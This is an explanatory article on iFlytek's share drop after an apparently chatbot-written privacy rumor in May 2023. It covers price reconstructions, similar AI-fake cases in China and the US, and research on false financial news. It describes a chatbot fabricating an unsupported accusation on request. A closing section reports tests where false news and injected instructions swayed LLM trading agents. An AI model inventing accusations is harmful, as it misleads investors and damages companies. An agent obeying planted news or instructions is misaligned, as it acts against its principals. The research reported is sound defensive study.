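# The fall in iFlytek's shares after an AI-generated rumor, May 2023

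## What happened on 24 May 2023

On Wednesday 24 May 2023, shares of iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition and artificial intelligence company, fell by more than 9 percent during trading and closed 4.26 percent down. An article alleging that the company collected users' personal data illegally was spreading online that day. Investors told iFlytek that a chatbot had written the article. The company agreed, treated the allegations as false and threatened legal action. The episode is an early case of a listed company blaming a fall in its share price on a large language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and generates a chatbot's answers.

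### The company and its shares

iFlytek began in 1999 as a spin-off from the University of Science and Technology of China, in the eastern city of Hefei. It makes software that recognises and produces speech, and sells it in products for schools, offices and cars. The state owns part of the company, and the mobile operator China Mobile is its largest shareholder. Its shares trade on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange.

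In the spring of 2023, much of the excitement about iFlytek's shares was about chatbots. The success of OpenAI's ChatGPT had set off a race among Chinese firms to offer an equivalent. The search company Baidu unveiled ERNIE Bot on 16 March but disappointed its investors, according to Taylor's *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut* (2023). iFlytek followed with SparkDesk on Saturday 6 May. At the launch in Hefei, its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, spoke to the program in Chinese and English and had it assess student essays and make up stories, according to Global Times' *China's iFlytek launches AI-generative language model SparkDesk to rival ChatGPT* (2023). The company also set a goal for SparkDesk to surpass ChatGPT in Chinese and match it in English by the end of October.

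After the launch, iFlytek's shares rose 9.3 percent to 63.42 yuan by 10:35 on Monday 8 May, according to *IFlytek Soars After Saying Its ChatGPT-Like AI Model Will Focus on Education* (Zhang, 2023). Those figures imply a close of about 58.02 yuan before the launch. The shares had lost most of that morning's gain by 23 May, the day before the article spread, when the price was near 59.09 yuan.

Even after the fall, iFlytek's shares were up more than 70 percent since the start of 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese artificial intelligence firm iFlytek blames chatbot-generated article*, the fullest English account of the episode. A later report supports this figure. Yicai Global described the 1 August close of 60.85 yuan as a rise of nearly 86 percent for the year, which implies a starting price of about 32.7 yuan. The closing price on 24 May was 73 percent above that.

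In 2023, China's daily price limit prevented iFlytek's shares from rising or falling more than 10 percent from the previous day's close. Trading could continue at the limit but not beyond it, so shareholders who still wanted to sell after a 10 percent fall had to wait for a buyer at that price. The shares had fallen by the full 10 percent six weeks earlier, on 10 April, closing at 58.95 yuan after a newspaper affiliated with China's cabinet warned of a bubble in AI stocks (Zhang, 2023, *China AI Stocks Tumble in Shanghai, Shenzhen on Bubble Warning*).

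Under the T+1 rule, investors cannot sell shares until the trading day after they buy them. Someone who bought iFlytek shares on the morning of 24 May and saw the article an hour later could not sell them until Thursday. Apart from any short sellers, who sell borrowed shares, everyone who sold that Wednesday had owned their shares since at least Tuesday.

Chinese investors call the kind of text that caused the alarm a "small essay" (*xiao zuowen*), an unsourced text about a company or a policy that circulates online and may move prices. Some are real leaks and others are invented, and a reader who receives one in a chat group often has no quick way to tell which. Waiting for the company to respond is also risky, because by then the share may have fallen to its daily limit and be hard to sell.

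### From the prompt to the company's reply

The article began with a prompt, the request that a user types into a chatbot. Caixin's *Iflytek Stock Plunges After Chatbot Cries Foul* (2023) translates it as "write a warning of major risks for Iflytek." The prompt implied that major risks existed but did not name any. The allegations were about privacy, which the prompt did not mention. That subject seems to have come from the chatbot's answer, unless the user had steered the conversation earlier, outside the screenshot.

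The answer alleged that iFlytek had violated its users' privacy. Investors who wrote to the company that day described the charge more specifically as illegal collection of user information for AI research. Caixin called the claims unsubstantiated. They may still have sounded plausible to some readers, because app stores had removed iFlytek's keyboard app in 2021 for breaking personal information rules on user consent for a cloud feature. iFlytek's share price fell sharply, and the company later corrected the fault. This account of the 2021 events comes from OECD's *iFlytek AI Input Method App Removed for Privacy Violations, Causing Stock Crash* (2021), an AI-written summary in an incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, so its details need some caution.

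A screenshot of the exchange then went viral. It is not known who took it, or where and at what hour it first appeared.

The published accounts also differ on the order of events. Caixin reports that the share price fell after the screenshot surfaced. According to investors cited by the South China Morning Post, an article circulated widely and people found out later that AI had written it. Readers who saw the screenshot could tell from the prompt that somebody had requested a warning about iFlytek, which the text alone would not have revealed. Both accounts may be right if the text circulated first and the screenshot followed to expose it, but nothing published settles the question.

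The timing of the fall is almost as vague. The newspaper reports that the shares fell more than 9 percent in "mid-day trading". Shenzhen's market closes for lunch from 11:30 to 13:00, so the phrase could mean late morning or early afternoon. It could also be a loose translation of *panzhong*, a Chinese market term for any time during the session. Without times for both the fall and the screenshot, nobody can tell from the published record which came first. This is one reason to doubt that the article caused the whole drop.

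That same day, two retail investors wrote separately to iFlytek through its investor relations website. Both suggested that the article had caused the price swing and said it had turned out to be AI-generated. The company replied that it agreed. The claim that a chatbot wrote the article therefore entered the public record through shareholders. The newspaper's account of the reply includes no explanation of how the company had checked. Caixin was more careful, writing that the article "appeared to be" chatbot-generated.

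In the rest of the reply, a representative said that iFlytek had a dedicated committee overseeing all privacy matters, which kept it in line with national standards. This describes a procedure and does not answer any particular allegation, though the unsourced article may have contained little specific enough to answer. The representative added that using large language models to generate falsehoods was illegal, and promised legal action against "any entity or individual who fabricates false information" to damage the company's name. China already had rules on AI-generated fakes. Earlier that month, Fortune (2023) had reported that police detained a man in Gansu province under these rules over an invented train crash.

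### The prices, rebuilt

The press published closing prices for Wednesday and Friday, with the percentage change for each day. The missing prices follow from those.

- Tuesday's close: 56.57 ÷ (1 − 0.0426) = 59.09 yuan.
- Wednesday's low: a fall of exactly 9 percent from 59.09 gives 53.77 yuan. The fall was larger than that, and the price limit ruled out anything below 53.18, so the low lay between the two.
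- Thursday's close: 56.63 ÷ 1.0183 = 55.61 yuan.

This assumes that the share paid no dividend in those days, since exchanges adjust the reference price when one falls due.

| Point in the week | Price in yuan | Change from previous close | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 23 May, close | 59.09 | – | calculated |
| Wednesday 24 May, low | 53.18 to 53.77 | −9 to −10% | calculated |
| Wednesday 24 May, close | 56.57 | −4.26% | published |
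| Thursday 25 May, close | 55.61 | −1.70% | calculated |
| Friday 26 May, close | 56.63 | +1.83% | published |

iFlytek's shares fell 9 percent from Tuesday's close to their lowest point on Wednesday, then recovered a little more than half of that loss to close down 4.26 percent. Some reports of the episode give the first figure and others the second, and both are correct. A shareholder who held all day lost 2.52 yuan a share, while one who sold near the bottom lost more than 5.30 yuan.

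If iFlytek had about 2.32 billion shares, the fall to Wednesday's close took some 5.8 billion yuan (about 830 million US dollars) off its market value, and the paper loss at the low exceeded 12 billion yuan. When China Mobile announced later that year that it might sell up to 23.2 million shares, Yicai Global equated this with 1 percent. The share count assumes that this meant 1 percent of the company. Only shareholders who sold realized any of these losses, and the English-language coverage does not give the trading volume near the low.

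The T+1 rule also affected buyers. An investor who bought shares at 53.77 yuan on Wednesday had a paper gain of 5.2 percent by the close but could not sell that day. At Thursday's closing price, the gain had fallen to 3.4 percent.

iFlytek's shares did not recover steadily after the company's statement. They slipped again on Thursday and ended Friday about 4.2 percent below Tuesday's close. They then climbed to a record high on 20 June, less than four weeks after the article. The Hong Kong financial news service Finet gives that date in a report on a different fall. According to its figures, the high was about 75.5 yuan, a third above the close on 24 May.

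iFlytek's shares also fell 9.97 percent to 46.70 yuan on 24 October 2023, after a parent reportedly found offensive passages about historical figures in a text on one of the company's learning tablets for children. This fall is easy to confuse with the one in May, but it did not involve a chatbot-written rumor about iFlytek.

### Which chatbot, and Baidu's part

The only published clue to which chatbot was used is the logo in the screenshot, which Caixin said closely resembled ERNIE Bot's. iFlytek did not say which chatbot it believed was responsible, and the South China Morning Post mentioned a local chatbot without naming it.

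A resemblance is weak evidence, particularly in the spring of 2023, when imitations of ERNIE Bot were circulating. Fortune (2023) reported in April that Baidu had sued the developers of several fake ERNIE apps, and Apple for hosting them. At least four were in the App Store on a single weekend. Baidu said at the time that it had no official app, and the only way to use the real chatbot was to apply for a test account. By the week before the iFlytek article, Baidu had also begun to offer ERNIE Bot to business clients in finance, software and education. The person who typed the prompt may therefore have used the real product or an imitation with the same logo. The image may also have been edited, as a screenshot alone does not prove that any chatbot produced the text in it.

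Naming Baidu would have been a serious step for iFlytek, because the two companies were direct competitors and iFlytek had launched SparkDesk less than three weeks earlier. iFlytek threatened legal action against whoever had fabricated the information, which could include a company as well as a person. It did not complain about the maker of the tool in that threat.

OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Article Causes iFlytek Stock Crash*, another machine-written summary from the same database, attributes the article to Baidu's language model and describes a public dispute between the two companies. But it dates the event to 24 May 2024, a year late, and an entry with such a basic error is not enough to establish the claim by itself. No statement by Baidu about the article has turned up to support it, and the only other evidence of Baidu's involvement so far is the appearance of a logo. The companies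 may still have had a dispute in the Chinese press that week.

### Legal aftermath

There is no trace of a lawsuit, an arrest or a fine following iFlytek's threat over the article, and nobody appears to have been publicly identified as its author. The matter could still have ended in an out-of-court settlement, or in a minor penalty that only a local Chinese outlet reported. iFlytek did not immediately respond when the South China Morning Post asked it for comment that Friday.

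A case would have had to establish who generated the text and who spread it. The person who typed the prompt may have been testing a new chatbot without intending to publish the result, and someone else may have passed it on as news. Because both are unknown, the motive is also unknown, including whether anyone involved had a position in iFlytek's shares.

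## Whether the article caused the fall

The false article probably deepened iFlytek's fall on 24 May 2023, but there is too little published evidence to say by how much. The whole Chinese market fell that day, and iFlytek's shares have closed down more than 4.26 percent on several other days for different reasons.

### What the market explains

Economists use an event study to separate the effect of a piece of news from other movements in a share's price. They estimate how the share would normally have moved, given what the market did that day, and subtract this from how it did move:

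abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

The actual return is the share price's percentage change over the day, and the market return is a stock index's percentage change over the same day. Beta measures how much the share usually moves when the index moves. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5 percent when the index falls 1 percent. Alpha is the share's average daily change when the index is flat. Researchers estimate both from daily prices before the event, usually over several months.

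On 24 May the Shenzhen Component Index, which covers large companies on iFlytek's exchange, fell 0.84 percent, according to Caixin's *Shanghai Composite Index Fell 1.28% on Wednesday* (2023). As an illustration, assume an alpha of 0 and a beta of 1:

−4.26 − (0 + 1 × −0.84) = −3.42 percent

On these assumptions, the market accounts for about a fifth of the fall. A beta of 2, which would be unsurprising for a fashionable technology share, gives an abnormal return of −2.58 percent. The market would explain the whole fall only if beta were about 5, which is implausible. The choice of index makes a moderate difference. With a beta of 1, the abnormal return is −2.98 percent using the Shanghai Composite and −3.90 percent using ChiNext, a Shenzhen index of younger companies.

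Alpha is hard to estimate here because iFlytek's shares had risen so quickly before the article, from about 32.7 yuan at the start of the year to 59.09 yuan, or roughly 0.6 percent per trading day. Counting all of that rise as alpha would increase the estimated abnormal loss to about 4.0 percent. This probably overstates the loss, because nobody could reasonably expect the shares to keep rising at that pace.

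An abnormal return also has to be large compared with the share's ordinary ups and downs. Suppose iFlytek's daily abnormal returns had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 3 percentage points. If they followed a bell curve, a fall of 3.42 percent or more would occur by chance on about one day in eight. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it would occur on about one day in 23. Finding the real value would require iFlytek's daily price history, but it may well have been closer to 3 points, since the share moved 9 or 10 percent on some days that spring.

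### The falls of April and October 2023

A broad index can also miss bad news that affects a single industry. On 10 April 2023, iFlytek fell 10 percent after the Economic Daily, the newspaper affiliated with China's cabinet, warned of signs of a bubble in ChatGPT-related shares. The Shenzhen Component fell 0.8 percent that day, according to Caixin's *Shanghai Composite Index Fell 0.37% on Monday* (2023), almost exactly as much as on 24 May. The formula gives iFlytek an abnormal return of −9.2 percent, even though the warning was about the whole sector. Zhang lists four other AI companies whose shares fell by between 10 and 17.3 percent, so iFlytek's fall was not unusual by comparison. Three of the four trade under a wider 20 percent limit, so iFlytek might have fallen further without its own limit.

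A smaller sell-off in AI shares could therefore account for some of the abnormal return on 24 May. An index of Chinese AI companies for that day would help settle this, but the reports on iFlytek's fall do not include one. The STAR 50, a Shanghai index with many technology companies, lost only 0.43 percent on 24 May, compared with 2.74 percent on 10 April, which is some indirect evidence against a sell-off.

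iFlytek's shares fell more on 24 October than they had in May, this time after reports about real content. Social media users shared photos of a parent's complaint that an iFlytek study tablet had shown a child an essay calling Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant", according to Reuters' *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*. Reuters could not verify the complaint, but iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, told Chinese media that a supplier had provided the content for a trial, and that both the supplier and iFlytek staff had faced punishment. Caixin's *Shanghai Composite Index Rose 0.78% on Tuesday* (2023) records that the Shenzhen Component rose 0.61 percent that day, so a market decline cannot explain any of iFlytek's loss.

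| Date in 2023 | Reported trigger | iFlytek | Shenzhen Component | Abnormal return (alpha 0, beta 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Newspaper's warning of an AI bubble | −10% | −0.80% | −9.2% |
| 24 May | False article about privacy | −4.26% | −0.84% | −3.42% |
| 24 October | Complaint about essay on study tablet | −9.97% | +0.61% | −10.58% |

Even the cause of the October fall is less clear than the headlines suggest. The complaints surfaced over the weekend, according to Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils Large Model “Spark 3.0”*, but the shares did not plunge until Tuesday afternoon. They had gained about 1.5 percent on Monday, based on Friday's close of 51.08 yuan and the Monday close implied by Tuesday's figures. iFlytek had also reported an 82 percent fall in quarterly profit the previous Thursday. Finet also cites this result and notes that institutions were among the five largest sellers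 on Tuesday. Professional investors may have sold because of the fall in profit, the complaints or both.

iFlytek's shares moved readily, and two later closing falls were larger than the one on 24 May 2023. The shares lost 5.1 percent on 20 October 2023, the day after the company reported lower third-quarter profit (Shi, 2023, *IFlytek's Shares Drop After AI Firm's Third-Quarter Profit Sinks*), and 6.1 percent on 8 July 2024, after it warned of a half-year loss (Zhang, 2024, *Chinese AI Pioneer iFlytek Sinks After First-Half Loss Warning*).

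The closest match to the May 2023 fall came in August 2024, when iFlytek's shares dropped nearly 6 percent during the day and closed down 3.31 percent, according to Pandaily's *iFlytek Responds to Stock Price Fluctuations* (2024). An investor had claimed on the forum Xueqiu that Huawei would end much of its business with iFlytek, and iFlytek replied that the two companies were still working well together. Pandaily called this "another" flash crash. Sharp dips with a partial rebound evidently also happened on days other than that of the AI-written article.

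### What the evidence from 24 May supports

The partial recovery of iFlytek's shares is some evidence that the article caused the fall. The shares dropped more than 9 percent and then regained over half of the loss before the close, as one would expect if a false claim frightened shareholders who then learned it was false. The two investors who wrote to the company blamed the article that day, and the press reports on the fall mention no other bad news about iFlytek.

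The investors' account is limited evidence because they could explain why they themselves were worried, but had no way of knowing why thousands of others sold. iFlytek had an interest in agreeing with them, since a fabricated article was a more comfortable explanation for the company than doubts about its high share price. An entry in the OECD's incident database also attributes the fall to the article, but the entry is machine-written and includes no price data or timing to support this.

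The fall might also have helped to spread the article. When a share drops suddenly, its holders look for a reason, and they would be likely to pass around a warning of "major risks". Neither Caixin nor the South China Morning Post gives exact times for the first post and the drop. With those times, researchers could run the event study minute by minute. If the shares were already falling steeply before the first post, the article did not start the fall, though it could still have made it worse.

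Friday's closing price, 4.2 percent below Tuesday's, also does not show whether the article caused the fall. Even if it did, the price might not have fully recovered after the denial, because some investors may have seen only the accusation, disbelieved the denial, or decided that a company so exposed to rumors deserved a lower price. Other news could also have moved the price in the two days after the fall. On Friday iFlytek rose 1.83 percent while the Shenzhen Component gained 0.12 percent, according to Caixin's *Shanghai Composite Index Rose 0.35% on Friday* (2023). That rise could have been a delayed recovery from the article or an ordinary daily gain.

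A full recovery would not have proved that the article caused the fall. Volatile shares often rebound after heavy selling, whatever the cause, because buyers step in at the lower price.

The removal of iFlytek's keyboard app in 2021 may have made shareholders quicker to act on the article. Those who remembered the fall in the share price that came with the removal could have sold without being sure that the new claim was true, because a repeat could lose them money and other people might sell first. The chatbot may even have written about privacy because its training text included reports of the removal, but this is speculation.

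### The Pentagon image and the Dongpeng video

There is better evidence that an AI fake affected prices in two other market falls. On 22 May 2023, two days before iFlytek's fall, Twitter accounts spread a false image of smoke beside the Pentagon. Hetzner (2023) reports in *Pentagon attack hoax that triggered brief market selloff illustrates pitfalls* that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank described "a very brief selloff" on US markets, but doesn't give the size of the dip or its length in minutes. Investors were already nervous about a possible US government default, which may have made them quicker to sell.

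Anyone near the Pentagon could see that there had been no explosion, and the Defense Department soon confirmed it. If prices fall after a report and rebound when officials deny it, that is fairly good evidence that the report caused the fall. A claim about how a company handles data is much harder to disprove. iFlytek could only describe its privacy committee and insist that the allegations were false.

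The other case concerns Dongpeng Beverage, a Chinese energy drink maker also known as Eastroc. On 22 June 2026 a video began circulating that appeared to show its founder, Lin Muqin, turning down his company's drink at a private dinner. By 26 June the Shanghai-listed shares had fallen 8 percent, from 120.6 to 110.9 yuan, according to an AI-written digest of Caixin's *The Man Behind China's Energy Drink Giant Faces a New Test* (2026).

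Dongpeng denied the story on the evening of Saturday 27 June. When trading resumed on Monday, the shares fell at first and then rose. That afternoon Shenzhen police announced that they had detained a man for using AI to make up the story, and the shares quickly rose to their daily limit and stayed there (Yicai, *东鹏饮料午后涨停*, 2026). The 10 percent gain took the price to about 122 yuan, slightly above its level before the fall.

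This is stronger evidence than anything available for iFlytek, because the price jumped right after an announcement that dealt only with the fake. Some of the earlier fall may have had other causes. Terry points out in *AI flap spotlights blue-collar image holding back China's homegrown Red Bull* that investors were already unenthusiastic about the company and that an index of Chinese food and drink shares lost 20.42 percent in the first half of 2026. Spread evenly, that decline is less than 1 percent over four trading days, which would account for only a small part of Dongpeng's 8 percent fall.

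OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video Causes Major Financial and Reputational Harm to Dongpeng Beverage*, another machine-written entry, puts the loss in market value at over 70 billion yuan, which is ten times too high. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily gives the loss as 超70亿元 (over 70 *yi* yuan) in *“东鹏老板不喝东鹏”竟是流量生意* (2026). One *yi* (亿) is 100 million, so 70 *yi* is 7 billion. The error probably came from translating *yi* as "billion". Terry also reports a loss of 7 billion yuan, for the Shanghai and Hong Kong shares combined.

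The company's market value confirms the lower figure. Caixin's digest says that Monday's 10 percent rise added more than 8 billion yuan, which implies that the company was worth around 80 billion yuan before the rise and 87 billion yuan before the video. A loss of 70 billion yuan would have been four-fifths of its value. The daily price limit rules that out, since even four consecutive falls of 10 percent would lower the share price by only 34 percent.

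### Studies of false financial news

A single case could be a coincidence, so researchers have compared many false articles. A 2017 early draft of *Fake News in Financial Markets*, by Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, described its approach as a series of "non-event" studies. It is hard to tell whether the market reacted too much or too little to real news, because nobody knows exactly what the news was worth. False news is worth nothing, so it should not move prices in an efficient market, where prices reflect all that is known. However, sensible investors may still react a little to a claim they cannot check in time.

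The published version, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (2023), examines articles from an undercover investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) into manipulated financial news on social media. The fraudulent articles increased trading by retail investors and raised share prices. After the SEC revealed the fraud, retail investors traded less on all news on these platforms, including genuine articles. For small companies, trading volume fell by 23.5 percent and price volatility by 1.3 percent. Fake articles may therefore do harm beyond the companies they describe by making people distrust accurate reports.

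Clarke and co-authors reached a more reassuring result in *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*. They compared legitimate articles on Seeking Alpha, a US website where investors publish their own analysis, with fake ones identified in an SEC crackdown on stock promotion schemes in April 2017. The fakes drew significantly more attention. Commenters showed no sign of being able to spot them, and the site's editors did only modestly better, although machine learning programs could identify them. Yet trading volume rose less and prices moved less around the fakes than around legitimate articles, so investors as a whole seem to have been more sceptical than the commenters.

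In *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*, Moss interprets a 2022 version of Kogan and colleagues' work as showing that investors react as strongly to false financial news as to real news. Clarke and co-authors found smaller reactions, and the size of the average effect remains uncertain, but both studies find that false articles increase trading.

These results apply only loosely to iFlytek. The articles came from American websites before modern chatbots, and the SEC cases involved stock promotion, which aims to push prices up. A closer parallel is Moss's example of Farmland Partners, a US company. In 2018 a pseudonymous writer accused it of possibly making up its earnings. The company called the claims false, but its shares fell by about 40 percent, far more than iFlytek's did and more than the Chinese price limit would have allowed in a day.

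Moss also found that companies with less transparent financial reports are more vulnerable to such attacks, according to University of Colorado Boulder (2025). Transparent reports help investors test a claim that a company invented its earnings, but they would have been of little use on 24 May, because iFlytek's accounts could not show whether it had collected its users' data illegally.

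## How false reports are written with AI and used for profit

The article about iFlytek began with one short prompt, and whoever typed it needed no knowledge of the company. A chatbot can invent the details of an accusation in seconds. Making money from a false report is harder, and some methods depend more on the share price than others.

### From prompt to accusation

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each as a plausible continuation of the text so far. It learns what is plausible from its training text, which is likely to include many real risk warnings about companies. Such warnings tend to describe a specific failing, such as inflated profits or misuse of customers' data, in a firm official tone. A model asked for a warning about iFlytek is therefore likely to produce a similar accusation, even if it has no evidence for it. Privacy is an obvious subject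 for such an accusation because iFlytek's products record people's voices.

A careful analyst asked for such a warning would look for evidence and might report finding none. A chatbot can do that too, but its training often favors producing the document the user requested. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common tests of language models make this worse, because answering "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong guess. Web search helps only if the model uses it well. The model might find an old event, such as the 2021 removal of iFlytek's keyboard app, and present it as current.

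Readers have few clues that such a report is fake. Clumsy phrasing exposed some invented notices in the past, but chatbots write fluently and can imitate the format of an official warning. Once someone copies the text into a chat group, or crops the prompt and logo out of a screenshot, nothing visible connects it to a chatbot. The people who forward it may believe it.

### Trading on iFlytek's fall

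No source shows that anyone behind the iFlytek article traded on it, but that week's prices give a rough idea of what a trader could have gained.

Suppose an investor who knew that the article was false bought 1,000 shares near Wednesday's low, at 53.77 yuan each. The T+1 rule prevented a sale before Thursday. At Thursday's close of 55.61 yuan, the result would have been:

1,000 × (55.61 − 53.77) = 1,840 yuan, or 3.4 percent

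Stamp duty and commissions would have taken roughly 90 yuan of this. The investor would also have held the shares overnight without knowing whether other shareholders would believe iFlytek's denial. If the price had fallen by the daily limit on Thursday, to 50.91 yuan, the investor would have lost 5.3 percent.

Existing shareholders had more freedom, because the T+1 rule lets them sell old shares and buy replacements on the same day. With perfect timing, a shareholder who sold at about 59.09 yuan and bought back at the low would have kept the same number of shares and gained 5.32 yuan on each.

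Chinese exchanges offered no options or futures on individual shares, so anyone who didn't own shares had to sell short to profit from the fall itself, selling borrowed shares and hoping to buy them back for less. In 2023 China allowed this only for approved shares, and retail investors needed at least 500,000 yuan in assets and six months of trading experience to open the necessary account. Their broker also needed shares to lend. Exchange rules prevented short sellers from offering shares below the latest traded price or closing their position on the day they opened it. Someone who sold short at 59.09 yuan on Wednesday morning would have gained 5.9 percent at Thursday's close, before the borrowing fee.

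Most people could not easily make money by trading on false bad news about a Chinese company. False good news is easier to exploit because its author can buy shares beforehand and sell them to people who believe the story.

### The soda ash case

Futures markets have fewer of these obstacles. A futures contract fixes a price today for a commodity to be delivered later. Traders in China can bet on a fall in futures prices as easily as on a rise, close their position the same day and put down only a fraction of the contract's value. One of the best-documented Chinese cases of a trader publishing AI-written falsehoods while trading involves futures on soda ash, a chemical used to make glass.

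Sun Zheyuan, a retail investor in Chengdu born in 1997, ran an account on Baidu's publishing platform. According to China Securities Journal's *用AI编造“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026), on 28 November 2023 he posted four similar articles claiming that a boiler failure had stopped soda ash production at a company in Inner Mongolia and that repairs would take at least half a year. Two days later, he posted 13 articles within 42 minutes claiming that an earthquake had damaged the company's factory. He had used AI tools to generate all 17 articles from rumors and reports about the company that he found online.

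The boiler articles had 2,061 reads by the next day and the earthquake articles 6,733. Two posts accounted for 45 percent of the total. Some investors used the Shenzhen exchange's question-and-answer site to ask the company about the claims, and others reported Sun to an investor hotline. The company's lawyers sent him a letter demanding that he stop.

Both stories implied a shortage of soda ash, and so a higher price. Sun posted both batches between the close of the day's futures trading at 15:00 and the start of the evening session at 21:00, finishing the second 12 minutes before the session began. The published accounts of the decision don't conclude that he was trying to influence the evening's trading, though the timing would have suited that aim. They also don't mention whether he had bet on a rise or a fall.

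Sun made about 85,000 yuan after fees from trading soda ash futures during this period. In August 2026 the CSRC's Sichuan bureau confiscated the gain and fined him 400,000 yuan. To earn as much from the iFlytek trade described above, a trader would have needed about 46,000 shares and 2.5 million yuan.

The bureau rejected all of Sun's defenses:

- He argued that the offense was minor and had no real effect on the market, and that he was not at fault. The bureau replied that he had clearly acted on purpose, because he had made up and published several articles without checking them, and that this had disrupted the normal flow of information in the futures market.
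- He denied that his trading profits came from the false information. The bureau held that any profit from futures trading during the period of the offense counted as illegal.
- He cited a long-standing mental illness and his cooperation with the investigation. The bureau had already taken his cooperation into account, and found that he had offered no proof that illness had left him unable to understand or control his actions.
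- He argued that the investigation had taken too long. The bureau replied that it had met the deadline, and that the authorities had discovered the offense within the two years allowed.

The case is weak evidence that the articles moved prices, because the bureau counted what Sun earned during a certain period and did not have to show that the articles caused the gain. National Business Daily reports that his trading profits formed a "complete causal chain", but China Securities Journal's more detailed account of the decision includes no such finding. Neither newspaper gives soda ash prices or the dates of his trades. The articles were read fewer than 9,000 times in total, so they may have had no measurable effect, and Sun might have made the same profit without them.

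### Earning money without trading

Many people who spread false stories about companies earn money by attracting readers. Online platforms share advertising income with account holders or pay them per view, so a shocking claim about a famous company can be profitable even if the company's share price doesn't move.

Police in Shanxi province uncovered an operation that rewrote articles in bulk with AI for profit, according to China Ningbo Net's *MCN机构如何织起“买号—洗稿—刷量”的黑灰产业链？* (2026). From July 2024 three suspects set up 55 agencies for managing online accounts and bought more than 2,000 accounts registered to other people, for 20 to 50 yuan each. They collected the platform's payments through the agencies. The police began investigating after a company complained in April 2026 about months of attacks. The accounts alone would have cost at least 40,000 yuan, so the suspects presumably expected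 to earn considerably more.

Other writers of false reports demand money from the companies they write about. In Shanghai, a blogger surnamed Wang published more than ten false articles, all generated by AI, about a technology company that had just announced new funding, according to IT Home's *自媒体博主利用AI生成不实文章敲诈企业230万元被抓* (2026). Wang had no professional background in the company's field. He asked for 300,000 yuan to remove the articles, then for 2 million yuan in "consulting" fees. Investors and business partners had already told the company they were worried. A commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, *AI造谣“产业化” 呼唤治理手段“系统化”* (2026), also lists paid debunking, in which people who profit from a rumor charge to refute it.

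A competitor can also benefit if customers or investors leave the company under attack. The benefit is hard to trace because it may come months later as ordinary sales. Suspicion of such attacks is common in China. The Ministry of Public Security described 14 cases of rumors about companies in *编造智驾事故、AI生成假车祸视频？警方通报* (2026), and in four of them the rumors claimed that companies had paid for smears or organized attacks on others. The police attributed none of the 14 to a competitor, concluding that ten people wanted followers and four were venting anger. There is also no evidence that a competitor commissioned the iFlytek article.

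### More posts, but not always more readers

AI lets a few people publish far more than they could by hand. In Shanghai, two people used it to produce false articles and images about car companies including Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests*. They ran thousands of accounts and published 700,000 posts before they were arrested on charges of illegal business operations. At ten minutes per post, writing that many by hand would have taken two people, each working 2,000 hours a year, about 29 years.

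The figure of 700,000 posts may be unreliable, because the summary it comes from is machine-written and other entries in the same database contain serious errors. The summary also doesn't include the period over which the posts appeared or the number of people who read them. Many may have been near-copies that hardly anyone saw.

False reports worked long before chatbots, and getting attention may be harder than producing text. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted one false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 index of large US companies had lost about 136 billion dollars in market value, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). The hackers needed the news agency's reputation far more than help with writing. In 2023, another investor created a false policy story about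 soda ash by changing the commodity's name in a real report about iron ore. Only two of the ministry's 14 cases involved AI tools, both to make fake videos.

The small sums earned in several AI cases also suggest that readers are hard to find. CCTV's *央视揭秘“AI洗稿”产业链* (2026) reports that Zhang, a man in Shanghai, recruited 1,099 account holders to post AI-rewritten articles on subjects such as long life. The platform paid out a little over 18,000 yuan in about two months, roughly 16 yuan per account, which Zhang had to share with the account holders. JRJ's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026) reports that two bloggers earned even less from spreading a false story in 2025 about a listed company's chip orders. One of them said that AI had generated his or her version.

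| Case | Output | Source of money | Reported sum in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, soda ash, 2023 | 17 posts | Futures trading | About 85,000 gained |
| Zhang, rewritten articles, 2024 | 1,099 recruited accounts | Platform payments | Over 18,000 received |
| Two bloggers, chip orders, 2025 | 2 articles | Not specified | 119.83 and 173.70 gained |
| Wang, technology company, 2026 | More than 10 articles | Extortion | 2.3 million demanded |

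The largest sum in the table is a demand, and the report does not mention any payment. But Wang's case shows that readers' scarce attention offers limited protection, because an extortionist needs only a few readers if they include the company's investors. When articles take little effort to write, a writer can also make more attempts to find an audience. One of Sun's 13 earthquake articles drew a third of that batch's reads, and he may not have known which one would succeed.

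### Trading programs that read false news

A false report gets noticed more easily when a program scans every item in a news feed. Some investors now use trading agents, programs that use a language model to analyze news and market data and choose what to buy or sell. In 2026, the US broker Robinhood began a trial that lets customers connect such agents to their accounts.

Wang and Saxena tested how easily false news changes an AI agent's decisions, in about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 US shares. Their main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024. Invented market information changed its decision in 62 percent of trials, while attempts to give it new instructions succeeded in 14 percent. The form of a report influenced the agent more than whether anyone had confirmed it. In one test, removing the named source or the signs of urgency from a false report cut its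 success rate from 100 percent to zero, although the claim stayed the same.

More capable models resisted some of the false reports. OpenAI's GPT-5 changed its decision in 45 percent of a smaller set of trials using five of the strongest attacks. A false report of a chief executive's arrest often changed its decision on the three shares it already held, but never on the two it did not hold. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the false items carried a warning label, but did so in 46 percent of trials when the same items looked like ordinary headlines. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and the main agent had no tools for checking a claim elsewhere, so the results may overstate the risk for a newer agent that has them.

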